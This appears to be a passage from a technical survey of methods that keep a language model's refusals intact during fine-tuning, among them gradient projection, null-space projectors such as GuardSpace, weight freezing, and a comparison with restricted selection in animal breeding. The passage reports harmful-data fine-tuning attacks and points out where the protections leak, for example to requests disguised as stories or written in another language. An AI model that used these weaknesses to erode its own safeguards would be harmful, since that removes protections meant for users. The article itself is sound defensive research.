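Adding more harmful data barely affects SafeGrad but makes every other method much worse. The result held on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where SafeGrad's average attack success rates were 2.9% and 5.8%. SafeGrad needs nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because the original model has to process the trusted prompts too.

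It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. SafeGrad also takes a safety step every time, and the main comparisons include no version that keeps the safety step and drops the projection. The algebra suggests that the two are hard to separate. Projecting a conflicting task gradient means adding a multiple of the safety gradient to it, so the whole update is

$$g_{\text{task}} + (\rho + k)\, g_{\text{safe}}, \qquad k = -\frac{g_{\text{safe}} \cdot g_{\text{task}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}$$

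This is a weighted sum of the two gradients, with the safety weight increased by exactly the amount needed to cancel the conflict. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, then $k$ is 0.05, and the projection has almost the same effect as a slightly larger $\rho$. While the model is still close to the original, the safety gradient is very short, so $k$ can be large. The projection is most useful then, because a fixed weight would be too weak.

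### Which gradient should give way?

The added safety step can also hurt the task. SafeGrad protects the safety loss from the task gradient but doesn't protect the task loss from the safety gradient. The two-weight example, with a step size of 0.1 and $\rho$ equal to 1, shows what happens under each arrangement:

| Gradient used for the step | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
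| Task only, (1, 0) | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Projected task only, (0.5, 0.5) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Task + safety, (0, 1) | 0 | −0.10 |
| Projected task + safety, as in SafeGrad, (−0.5, 1.5) | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Task + projected safety, (1, 1) | −0.10 | 0 |
| Both projected, as in gradient surgery, (0.5, 1.5) | −0.05 | −0.10 |

SafeGrad's step makes the task loss rise here, but real conflicts are much milder. At a cosine of −0.16, the strongest conflict Yi and colleagues report, the task loss would rise only if the safety gradient were more than about six times as long as the task gradient. That fits the small loss of accuracy in their experiments.

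Projecting both gradients lowers both losses in the table, but *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) projects only one, chosen at random, when the gradients conflict. The aim is to favour neither objective over the whole of training and to avoid shrinking the update more than necessary. In the paper's tests, a version that projected both gradients had either a higher attack success rate or lower task accuracy. However, random choice is a problem for anyone who wants to hold safety fixed. When the safety gradient is the one projected, the task gradient keeps its harmful component, and the remaining safety step may be too small to cancel it. If the task gradient in the example were (2, 0), such a step would raise the safety loss by 0.1.

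### Do harmless data produce a conflict at all?

A one-sided rule can help only if the gradients conflict. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between them for different shares of harmful data. It was 0.02 with entirely harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with entirely harmful data. On those figures, SafeGrad's projection would have had little to remove in the case that matters here, where a developer fine-tunes on harmless data and the refusals weaken by accident. The experiments in the table don't test that case, because every mixture contained harmful examples.

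Gao and colleagues do find conflicts on harmless data. They report negative inner products in a large fraction of training steps when fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of film-review task. But their safety loss is more demanding, because it requires the model to refuse even when they switch off the neurons (individual entries in its activations) that best predict whether a prompt is harmful. The original model has not learned to do that, so reducing the safety loss requires a substantial change, which is more likely to conflict with the task.

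Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also report that task and safety gradients often oppose each other, and that fine-tuning can reduce safety even when the data are entirely harmless. The disagreement is unresolved. A cosine near zero between the two gradients at each step does not prove that the model will keep its refusals, because the inner product ignores the curvature of the loss. If curvature causes most of the damage, projecting out the current safety gradient prevents only the smaller part of it.

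### SPF: a small safety subspace

Zhang, Hu and colleagues based their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), on the finding that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, meaning one with few dimensions, while task gradients spread over many more. One direction dominates the safety subspace. They found that a single safety example is enough to estimate this direction, so SPF needs far less safety data than SafeGrad's 100 prompts. SPF uses the direction to identify the safety subspace and removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with it.

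If the claim holds, the restriction should interfere little with learning the task. A task gradient that spreads over thousands of dimensions loses little when a method removes a few of them, unless it points mostly along those few. Zhang, Hu and colleagues prove that training under SPF still converges on the task and that the safety drift stays within a bound. In their experiments, SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the training data were adversarial.

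In *Safety at One Shot*, an overlapping team (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on summaries of conversations, then trained them for ten passes on a single harmful question paired with a refusal. The fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 30.9%, and training on the one example lowered it to zero. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.1% to 33.9% and then fell to 10.3%, and the rate for Mistral-7B rose from 23.6% to 45.2% and then fell to 18.5%. Scores on the summarising task fell by at most 0.3 points.

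This is a repair after training, not a projection, but it supports SPF's premise. One refusal could hardly restore hundreds of others unless their gradients had much in common. However, an algorithm selected the example from 256 candidates, so a developer who picks a single prompt by hand may do worse.

The same team decomposed the safety gradient into separate directions, ordered by size, and found that a few of them accounted for most of the gradient. For a single short example, this is partly guaranteed, because the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token. A 30-token example therefore cannot produce a rank above 30. The comparison with task gradients is more informative, since those could also have been concentrated in a few directions, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that they are not.

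*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) offers a possible reason why only a few directions are important. In its account, fine-tuning undoes safety training along one persistent direction that early training created. But whether safety occupies a small subspace is disputed. Seth and colleagues point to work in which safety and capability updates could not be separated linearly. If so, any subspace large enough to contain the safety behaviour would also contain much of what the task needs. They also observe that researchers usually test a protective method on their own fine-tuned models, with their own judge and choice of competing methods. The results for SPF and SafeGrad therefore can't show which protects better.

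### OGPSA: the same projection with the roles reversed

Safety training can itself make a model worse at following instructions or answering factual questions. Sun and colleagues use the projection to address this in a method called OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). Here the model is trained on the safety gradient, and the protected directions are the gradients of losses on general abilities.

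The standard version of OGPSA protects two directions, one calculated from 200 examples of helpful answers and the other from 200 examples that test truthfulness. It removes the components along both directions from every safety gradient, whether they are positive or negative, so it follows the two-sided rule. The gradients change as the weights change, so the method recalculates the two directions at regular intervals.

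Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 safety examples. The results below are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. One baseline mixes 10,000 general examples into the safety data. Higher scores are better on every test, including StrongREJECT, which uses harmful requests.

| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA (facts) | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (instructions) |
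|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 56.6 | 1.90 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.7 | 0.25 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| Llama, DPO + general data | 57.3 | 2.59 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama, DPO + OGPSA | 85.9 | 3.05 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen, original | 44.8 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen, DPO | 63.6 | 1.57 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, DPO + general data | 46.9 | 3.29 | 73.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, DPO + OGPSA | 72.6 | 3.35 | 72.8 | 63.4 |

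For Llama, the projection prevented most of the damage to instruction-following but gave up some of the safety gain, as one would expect from a restriction. Mixing in general data protected the abilities about equally well but cancelled nearly all of the safety gain. For Qwen, OGPSA produced a safer model than unrestricted training did. The first-order argument can't explain this, because removing part of a gradient never makes the training loss fall faster for the same step size. The restricted model may have generalised better from its training to the test prompts.

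The paper's overall figures need more caution because they average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, which lets a change in one tiny score dominate. In the runs that used ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, OGPSA raised Llama's average gain over the original model from 19.7% to 33.0%. Llama scored 1.90% on SimpleQA before safety training, 0.28% after safety training without OGPSA, and 3.28% with OGPSA. That three-point difference accounts for the entire improvement in the average. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be slightly higher for unrestricted training (31.4%) than for OGPSA (28.6%). Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

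In the ablations on Qwen, which change one feature of the method at a time, the projection protected the ability whose gradient it used and did little for the other. Protecting only the helpfulness direction left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, not far above the 1.57% of unprotected DPO, while protecting only the truthfulness direction brought it to 3.17%.

Recalculating the directions also improved Qwen's SimpleQA score, which was 3.35% with new directions every five steps and 1.50% with the initial directions kept throughout. The lower score was no better than without any projection. MMLU scores, however, were highest with the fixed directions. For ordinary fine-tuning, where Sun and colleagues recalculated the directions every 30 steps, OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without it and just over four hours with general data mixed in.

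## How do null-space and freezing methods protect a safety behaviour?

Gradient projection keeps a safety loss from rising, but only approximately and over small steps. Null-space methods aim to keep each layer's output on a sample of harmful prompts exactly the same, however far training moves the weights. Freezing methods leave the weights that matter most for safety unchanged and train the rest.

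### Why the outputs stay the same

The developer first runs a set of harmful prompts through the original model and records the activations that reach a weight matrix $W$. These become the columns of a matrix $X$, with one column for every token of every prompt. After an update, the layer computes

$$(W+\Delta W)X = WX + \Delta W X$$

If $\Delta W X = 0$, the output is unchanged for every token represented in $X$. This is exact, so it holds regardless of the size of $\Delta W$ or the curvature of the loss.

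The first trained matrix receives the same activations as before fine-tuning, because nothing earlier in the model has changed. If it meets the condition, it produces the same output, so the next trained matrix also receives its original $X$. The token probabilities therefore stay the same as long as every trained matrix meets the condition. If one does not, the later ones receive activations that were not in their samples, and the guarantee no longer holds.

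Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and all the harmful activations are multiples of (1, 1). Without the restriction, training would add (3, 1) to the weights, which would change the output for the harmful activation (2, 2) by 8. The closest update that leaves the output for harmful activations unchanged is (1, −1). For a task activation of (1, 0), this update changes the output by 1 instead of 3, so the layer can still learn something from it, but it can't learn from task activations that are multiples of (1, 1).

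In general, every row of $\Delta W$ must be perpendicular to every column of $X$. Since $X$ can have many thousands of columns, researchers work with the uncentred covariance matrix $C = XX^{\top}$, whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. If $q$ is a direction with $Cq = 0$, then $q^{\top}XX^{\top}q = \lVert X^{\top}q \rVert^2 = 0$, so $q$ is perpendicular to every recorded activation. The null space of $C$ therefore contains exactly the directions that the update may use.

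The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions $q_i$, and each has an eigenvalue

$$\lambda_i = \sum_t (q_i \cdot x_t)^2$$

where $x_t$ is the activation for token $t$. An eigenvalue of zero means that none of the sampled tokens used that direction. If the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues form the columns of $\hat{Q}$, the projector is $P = \hat{Q}\hat{Q}^{\top}$. It satisfies $PX = 0$, so any update of the form $\Delta W P$ leaves the outputs on the sample unchanged.

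### Earlier projections

Shipeng Wang and colleagues used this construction in 2021 for continual learning. AlphaEdit (2025) applied it to editing what a language model knows, confining each edit to the null space of the knowledge that should stay unchanged.

SaLoRA (2025) applied a related projection to safety. It keeps the changes in a layer's output perpendicular to an estimated set of safety features, according to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026). The output on a harmful prompt can therefore still change in other directions. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics, the attack success rate was 30.8% with SaLoRA and 25.9% with ordinary LoRA.

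Safe LoRA (2024) corrects the update after training and needs no prompts. It treats the weight difference between versions of a model with and without safety training as the safety subspace. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it then projects a LoRA update onto this subspace if the update differs too much from its projection. Safe LoRA moves updates into directions associated with safety, whereas null-space methods keep updates out of the directions that harmful prompts use. *CSULoRA* (2026) starts from the same weight difference but describes it as only a proxy, because it may also include changes unrelated to safety.

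*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Safe LoRA on models fine-tuned on one task after another. For a Llama model, it lowered the attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3%, but the model refused 43.7% of harmless requests, up from 11.1%. For a Mistral model with the same similarity threshold, the attack success rate was slightly higher with Safe LoRA than without it. A stricter threshold worked much better in a separate run, so the method evidently needs tuning for each model.

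### GuardSpace step by step

GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, combines the null-space projector with a special starting point for LoRA. It first records activations for 520 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection and computes $C$ for each layer.

The next step is to find the part of $W$ that matters least on these prompts. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple rank-one pieces, ordered by size. GuardSpace applies it to $WC$ instead of $W$:

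$$WC = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $C$ magnifies what $W$ does along directions that harmful prompts use heavily, so these directions dominate the pieces with large singular values $\sigma_i$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ then recovers the original matrix, still divided into the same pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i\, (v_i^{\top}C^{-1})$$

This fails if $C$ has no inverse. If no prompt uses a given direction, $WC$ contains no information about what $W$ does there, and no later multiplication can recover it. GuardSpace therefore adds the same positive number, the average diagonal entry times a scaling factor, to every diagonal entry of $C$. It repeats this until $C$ multiplied by its computed inverse is close enough to the identity matrix. Each addition raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so unused directions get a small positive weight.

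GuardSpace takes the 128 pieces with the smallest singular values and turns them into the starting values of the LoRA matrices. Half of each singular value, in the sense of its square root, goes into $B$ and the other half into $A$:

$$B = U_r\sqrt{\Sigma_r}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\Sigma_r}\,V_r^{\top}C^{-1}$$

The subscript $r$ marks the last 128 pieces. Here $BA$ starts as the part of the original matrix that contributes least on harmful prompts, whereas ordinary LoRA starts with $BA = 0$.

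The projector $P$ comes from a second set of 520 prompts. (The paper calls this collection RealToxicityPrompts, although its citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful instructions.) GuardSpace freezes $W' = W - BAP$, using the starting values of $B$ and $A$, and the layer computes $(W' + BAP)x$. At the start this equals $Wx$, so the model behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes the two small matrices to $B^*$ and $A^*$. For the sampled prompts $PX = 0$, and therefore

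$$(W' + B^*A^*P)X = W'X = WX$$

The decomposition needs an invertible covariance matrix, which may require adding to the diagonal. The projector $P$ must be computed from the matrix before any such addition. An invertible matrix has no zero eigenvalues, so $P$ would be zero and training would have no effect on the layer.

### How well GuardSpace works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, which were school mathematics problems from GSM8K, mixed in most runs with harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the model had an attack success rate of 2.4% and solved 13.8% of the test problems. The strongest competing method was AsFT, which uses the same weight difference as Safe LoRA and penalises the part of an update that does not lie along that difference.

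| Method | Attack success, no harmful data | Attack success, 10% harmful | Attack success, 20% harmful | Accuracy, no harmful data | Accuracy, 10% harmful | Accuracy, 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 8.8 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 24.6 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 24.4 |

The paper's main comparison, 3.6% against 14.4%, comes from the mixture with 10% harmful data. With harmless data alone, AsFT protects just as well. The table's rates are all multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 test prompts, so the difference between 2.4% and 2.8% is probably a single response. GuardSpace's main advantage is that harmful training examples barely affect it, which is more valuable to a company that trains on customers' data than to a developer whose data are clean.

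The projector provides nearly all of GuardSpace's protection. With 10% harmful data, removing it raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 52.0%, while replacing GuardSpace's starting point with the usual zero raised it only to 5.2%. The starting point seems to help more with the task than with protection, since keeping it without the projector gave an accuracy of 28.6%, against 23.8% for ordinary LoRA. But GuardSpace trains matrices of rank 128 and the LoRA baseline has rank 8, so some of the difference may come from the extra trainable weights.

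### Where the guarantee stops

The equation covers only the sampled prompts. For any other prompt, the activation $x$ has one part within the directions that the sampled activations span and one part outside them, and the update acts only on the part outside. In the two-input example, a new harmful prompt might have the activation (1, 1.2). The unrestricted update would change its output by 4.2, and the restricted update would change it by −0.2. A prompt that resembles the sample therefore gets most of the protection, but a request disguised as a story or written in another language may get much less.

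Attack success rates were low on test prompts that were not in the sample, so the protection extends to new prompts. But the sample has to be reasonably large. When the projector was computed from 120 prompts, 24.8% of attacks on GuardSpace succeeded, compared with 4% to 6% with more than 220. Taking the 520 prompts from a different collection made little difference.

The sample also consists of prompts without responses, so the exact guarantee ends with the first token of the answer. Once the model has written "I", for example, the activations for that token are not in the sample, and training may have changed what follows. The first few tokens strongly influence whether a model refuses, which may explain why the method works as well as it does. A developer could extend the guarantee by including written refusals in the sample, but this would leave fewer directions for learning the task.

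Eigenvalues are also seldom exactly zero. If 520 prompts have 20 tokens each, they supply 10,400 activations, while an activation in Llama-2-7B typically has 4,096 entries. That is enough for the sample to use every direction at least slightly, which would leave no null space. Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, but their models do learn, so the software presumably treats very small values as zero.

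Other researchers set an explicit cut-off. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) studies models that write long chains of reasoning, which produce even more tokens. Its method protects the directions that account for 99% of the activations' total squared length and leaves the rest free for fine-tuning. This usually leaves plenty of room. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about removing knowledge from models, protecting 95% of the variance used only 9.5% of the input dimensions in one type of attention matrix.

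With a cut-off, the guarantee becomes a bound. If the update uses only directions with eigenvalues below $\gamma$, then

$$\lVert \Delta W X \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert \Delta W q_i \rVert^2 \le \gamma\, \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The total squared change in the layer's outputs over the sample is at most $\gamma$ times the squared size of the update. A larger update can therefore do more damage, unlike when the eigenvalues were exactly zero. As *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) notes, a lower cut-off tightens the bound but leaves fewer directions for the update.

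The bound also treats all changes in the output alike. An eigenvalue measures how much the activations vary along a direction, not how much the refusal depends on it. A direction that carries 1% of the variance could still be the one that later layers use to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

One of GuardSpace's results is a sign of such leaks. Its attack success rate stayed low with adapters of rank 128 to 512 but jumped at rank 1,024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that at that rank the trainable part includes pieces of $W$ that matter for safety. With an exact projector, the rank could not affect the sampled prompt tokens, so the harm must have come through prompts, response tokens or weakly used directions that the guarantee does not cover.

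### NSPO: protecting abilities during safety training

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, which protects a model's general abilities while training it to be safer, rather than protecting its safety during other training. Sun and colleagues also do this, using gradient projection.

NSPO builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and a separate classifier scores their safety. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Before training, NSPO runs 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model to obtain $C$ for each layer. It keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005, builds $P$ from them, and multiplies every safety gradient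 $g$ by $P$ before updating the weights.

Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough step along the projected gradient still improves the safety objective. The inner product of $g$ with $gP$ equals $\lVert gP \rVert^2$, which can't be negative, so the restricted step never opposes the original one to first order. The restricted step can still be very short if little of the gradient lies in the null space.

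Two models were trained on 11,000 prompts. The first two columns of results are attack success rates and the other three are general ability scores, all in per cent.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K (mathematics) | MATH (harder mathematics) | AlpacaEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 27.1 | 93.2 |
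| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 | 94.3 |

Abilities hardly changed, apart from a drop of about three points in Llama's instruction score. Standard GRPO protects abilities differently, by penalising divergence from the original model's output probabilities. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, training without either protection made the models much safer but less capable. The penalty preserved their abilities but removed much of the safety gain, because it pulls the model back towards the original on every training prompt, including the harmful ones. The projection lets the model change its answers to harmful prompts, but only through directions that the general examples hardly use.

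As the bound predicts, lowering the cut-off preserved general abilities better but reduced the gain in safety. Increasing the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000 had the same effect, which Niu and colleagues attribute to a smaller null space. A simpler reason may be that their formula defines $C$ as a sum over tokens rather than an average, so doubling the sample roughly doubles each eigenvalue and pushes more of them above a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 0.0005 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sample size.

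NSPO's guarantee is also weaker than GuardSpace's. NSPO projects the gradient before the optimiser uses it, so AdamW can reintroduce some of the change that the projection removed, as it can with any projected gradient. GuardSpace builds the projector into the layer, so no optimiser can undo it.

### WSR-Tune: changing coordinates before freezing

The simplest protection is to find the weights that matter for safety and freeze them during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues tried this on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B. They measured the average attack success rate over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals.

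| Training | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights frozen | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights frozen | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights frozen | 18.4 |
| WSR-Tune, 10% frozen | 14.7 |

Freezing half of the weights still left the model less safe than freezing a tenth of them with WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues' method.

The two-input layer helps to explain why. If the harmful activations are multiples of (1, 1), the output depends on the sum of the two weights, $w_1 + w_2$. Freezing $w_1$ doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change $w_2$, and freezing both prevents the layer from learning anything. But the same two weights can also be expressed as

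$$c_1 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Freezing $c_1$ fixes the output for every harmful activation and leaves $c_2$ free for the task. The allowed updates are the multiples of (1, −1), as with the null-space projector.

WSR-Tune makes this change of coordinates for whole layers. It records activations for harmful prompts together with written refusals, so unlike GuardSpace it also samples response tokens. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix form the columns of a matrix $U$, and the weights in the new coordinates are

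$$\widetilde{W} = WU$$

Because $U$ only rotates the coordinates, $\widetilde{W}U^{\top}$ equals $W$. Column $j$ of $\widetilde{W}$ describes how the layer's outputs respond to direction $j$. Freezing the columns for all the directions that the harmful prompts use would be the same as null-space projection.

WSR-Tune freezes individual entries instead of columns. It scores each entry by how sensitive the safety loss is to it, measured by summing the absolute values of the gradient over the safety examples, and freezes the top 10% in each layer. A direction may therefore be fixed for one output and free for another. This gives up the guarantee, since an unfrozen entry in a heavily used direction can change the outputs even on the sampled prompts. However, the choice of what to freeze now depends on the refusals as well as the size of the activations.

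The change of coordinates looks less important in another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K. With nothing frozen, the model had an average attack success rate of 20.8% and an accuracy of 41.2%. Freezing entries with high scores lowered these to 9.2% and 40.4% in the original coordinates, and to 6.9% and 39.0% in the new ones. Most of the protection here came from choosing the weights by their gradients. Rotating the coordinates made the model slightly safer but slightly less accurate.

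The amount frozen also mattered little in the new coordinates. The attack success rate was 6.8% with 1% of the entries frozen, 6.9% with 10% and 8.1% with 30%. Perhaps freezing a few entries provides nearly all the protection. The rotation could also help by itself, because AdamW rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the coordinate system. Kim and colleagues' comparison starts at 1%, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

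Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the protection is, using activations from safety and task examples that they had not used to choose the frozen entries. In the original coordinates, the frozen entries covered 32% of the squared length of the safety activations and 29% for the task activations. In the new coordinates, they covered 53% and 36%. The rotation makes the protection more selective, but it does not separate safety from the task completely, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that it does.

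The version for LoRA is less strict. It freezes the highest-scoring entries of both small matrices, but the update depends on their product, so a frozen entry's effect can still change when the other matrix does. On GSM8K, this version lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 25.9% to 7.4% and its accuracy from 36.2% to 33.5%. After training on news classification, the attack success rate was 8.0% with the protection and 7.5% without it.

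## Are the breeder's restriction and the gradient projection the same calculation?

For one improved trait and one restricted trait, the restricted index and the gradient projection are the same formula, with covariances between breeding values in the index and inner products between gradients in the projection. With several restrictions, the formulas still match exactly if the breeder knows the breeding values without error. The methods differ in how they obtain these numbers and in what happens to the update afterwards.

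Several papers connect breeding equations to training algorithms, but they cover selection and training in general, not restricted traits or safety behaviour. This section therefore has to compare the two restrictions using their formulas.

### Lande's equation and the gradient step

The breeder's equation for several traits, $R = GP^{-1}S$, contains the list $P^{-1}S$, which biologists call the selection gradient. It measures how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, after allowing for the correlations between measurements. In the 1970s Russell Lande showed that, for normally distributed traits under natural selection, this list is the gradient of the logarithm of mean fitness. The change in the trait means $\bar z$ is then

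$$\Delta \bar z = G\,\nabla \ln \bar W$$

where $\bar W$ is mean fitness. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, describes this as a modified gradient step: the population climbs the fitness surface, but $G$ deflects its direction.

A breeder sets the selection gradient by choosing an index. Since $S = iPb/\sigma_I$, the selection gradient $P^{-1}S$ is the index coefficients $b$ multiplied by a constant. For the turkeys, selection on young weight alone has coefficients (1, 0), but $Gb$ is (0.1, 0.21), so adult weight rose too.

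Now suppose that a developer measures several behaviours, each with its own loss $L_j$ and gradient $g_j$, and trains on a mixture of them with weights $c_j$. The update is $-\eta \sum_j c_j g_j$. For a small step, the loss for behaviour $k$ then changes by

$$\Delta L_k \approx -\eta \sum_j (g_k \cdot g_j)\, c_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta L \approx -\eta\, K c$$

The matrix $K$, which holds the inner products between the behaviours' gradients, takes the place of $G$, and the weights $c$ take the place of the index coefficients. The minus sign appears because training lowers losses, whereas selection raises traits. A diagonal entry of $K$ is a gradient's squared length, which determines how fast a behaviour changes when the developer trains on it directly. The other entries determine how much training on one behaviour changes another as a side effect. The cosine of the angle between two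 gradients corresponds to the genetic correlation between two traits.

The resemblance has a simple cause. Suppose that each gene adds a fixed amount to each trait and that the genes vary independently. If gene $l$ has effects $u_l$ on U and $r_l$ on R, and its variance in the population is $v_l$, then

$$G_{UR} = \sum_l v_l\, u_l\, r_l$$

Each effect $u_l$ is the slope of trait U with respect to gene $l$, so together the effects form the gradient of U. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) derives the general case, in which genes may vary together. The covariance of two traits is then the inner product of their gradients, weighted by the covariance matrix of the genotype. If the genes vary independently and each has a variance of 1, $G$ is the matrix of inner products between the traits' gradients.

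### Deriving the exact match

To hold R still, the two-trait index must satisfy $G_{UR}b_U + G_{RR}b_R = 0$. To hold the safety loss still, the mixture of gradients must satisfy

$$(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}})\,c_{\text{task}} + (g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}})\,c_{\text{safe}} = 0$$

Setting the first coefficient to 1 in each case gives

$$I = P_U - \frac{G_{UR}}{G_{RR}}\,P_R \qquad\qquad g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}}}{g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

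The two-weight model used earlier, with task gradient (1, 0) and safety gradient (−1, 1), becomes a breeding problem if each weight is replaced by a gene. The first gene raises U by 1 and lowers R by 1, and the second raises R by 1 without affecting U. If both genes have a variance of 1, then $G_{UR}$ is −1 and $G_{RR}$ is 2, and the restricted index is U + 0.5R. The first gene raises this index by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the second also raises it by 0.5, so selection favours both equally and their effects on R cancel. These two effects match the projected gradient in the two-weight model, which was (0.5, 0.5).

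For several restrictions, the counterpart is the index built from genomic predictions, in which one covariance matrix $\Gamma$ replaces both $P$ and $G$. Substituting $K$ for $\Gamma$, with a value of 1 on the task and 0 on everything else, gives

$$g_{\text{proj}} = g_{\text{task}} - Z\,(Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}Z^{\top}g_{\text{task}}$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the safety gradients. This is the same as $g_{\text{task}} - UU^{\top}g_{\text{task}}$, the projection for several protected directions, except that the developer doesn't have to make the directions perpendicular first.

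The classic index also contains $P$, which has no counterpart in a plain gradient step. A breeder can change genes only by selecting animals using noisy measurements, while training changes the weights directly. Gradient projection therefore matches the index of a breeder who knows every breeding value exactly. Satoh's restricted breeding values, which restricted BLUP would give if the records were perfect, have this form.

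Null-space methods use similar algebra but impose many more restrictions. They fix every output of a layer on the sampled prompts, rather than one average loss. A turkey breeder would do something similar by fixing the weight of every bone and muscle to control adult weight. These methods are closer to breeding theory than gradient projection is in one respect, because a layer's output is linear in its weights, just as the theory treats a trait as linear in the effects of genes. The restriction therefore holds whether or not the steps are small.

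### What earlier papers establish

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes natural selection and many training algorithms in the same form, where each update is a force multiplied by a matrix called the metric, plus a bias and random noise. In Lande's equation, the force is the selection gradient and the metric is a covariance matrix. In plain gradient descent, the metric is the learning rate, which is the same for every weight. Newton's method uses the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives as the metric, which shortens steps in sharply curved directions.

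Frank derives this law from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's mean into the part from some types becoming more common and the part from the types themselves changing. The Price equation is true by definition, and Frank describes the resulting law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. The law can show that two procedures have the same structure, but not that a method that works in one field will work in the other.

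Frank's force can include constraints on improvement, so a restriction can be part of it. The breeder uses multipliers to subtract a correction from the economic weights, and the developer subtracts a multiple of the safety gradient from the task gradient. Both corrections change the force but not the metric.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent" but criticises Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative". Grimmer argues that the law can label the parts of an algorithm without identifying an evolutionary process that would produce them. Grimmer starts from a population that undergoes selection and random mutation, and follows one small lineage within it. The lineage's mean moves by its genetic variance multiplied by the gradient of log fitness, so the variance acts as a learning rate. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with the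 right amount of added noise faithfully simulates such a lineage. But the proof requires asexual reproduction, so that lineages never mix, and therefore does not cover sexually reproducing animals such as turkeys.

Vanchurin derives Lande's equation by a different route, matching the genotype to a network's weights and the traits to the states of its neurons. Comparing the two restrictions requires matching traits to losses instead. Vanchurin also shows that Lande's equation is only a first approximation. A skewed trait distribution adds a term that depends on the curvature of fitness, and this term could change a restricted trait even if the first-order change is zero.

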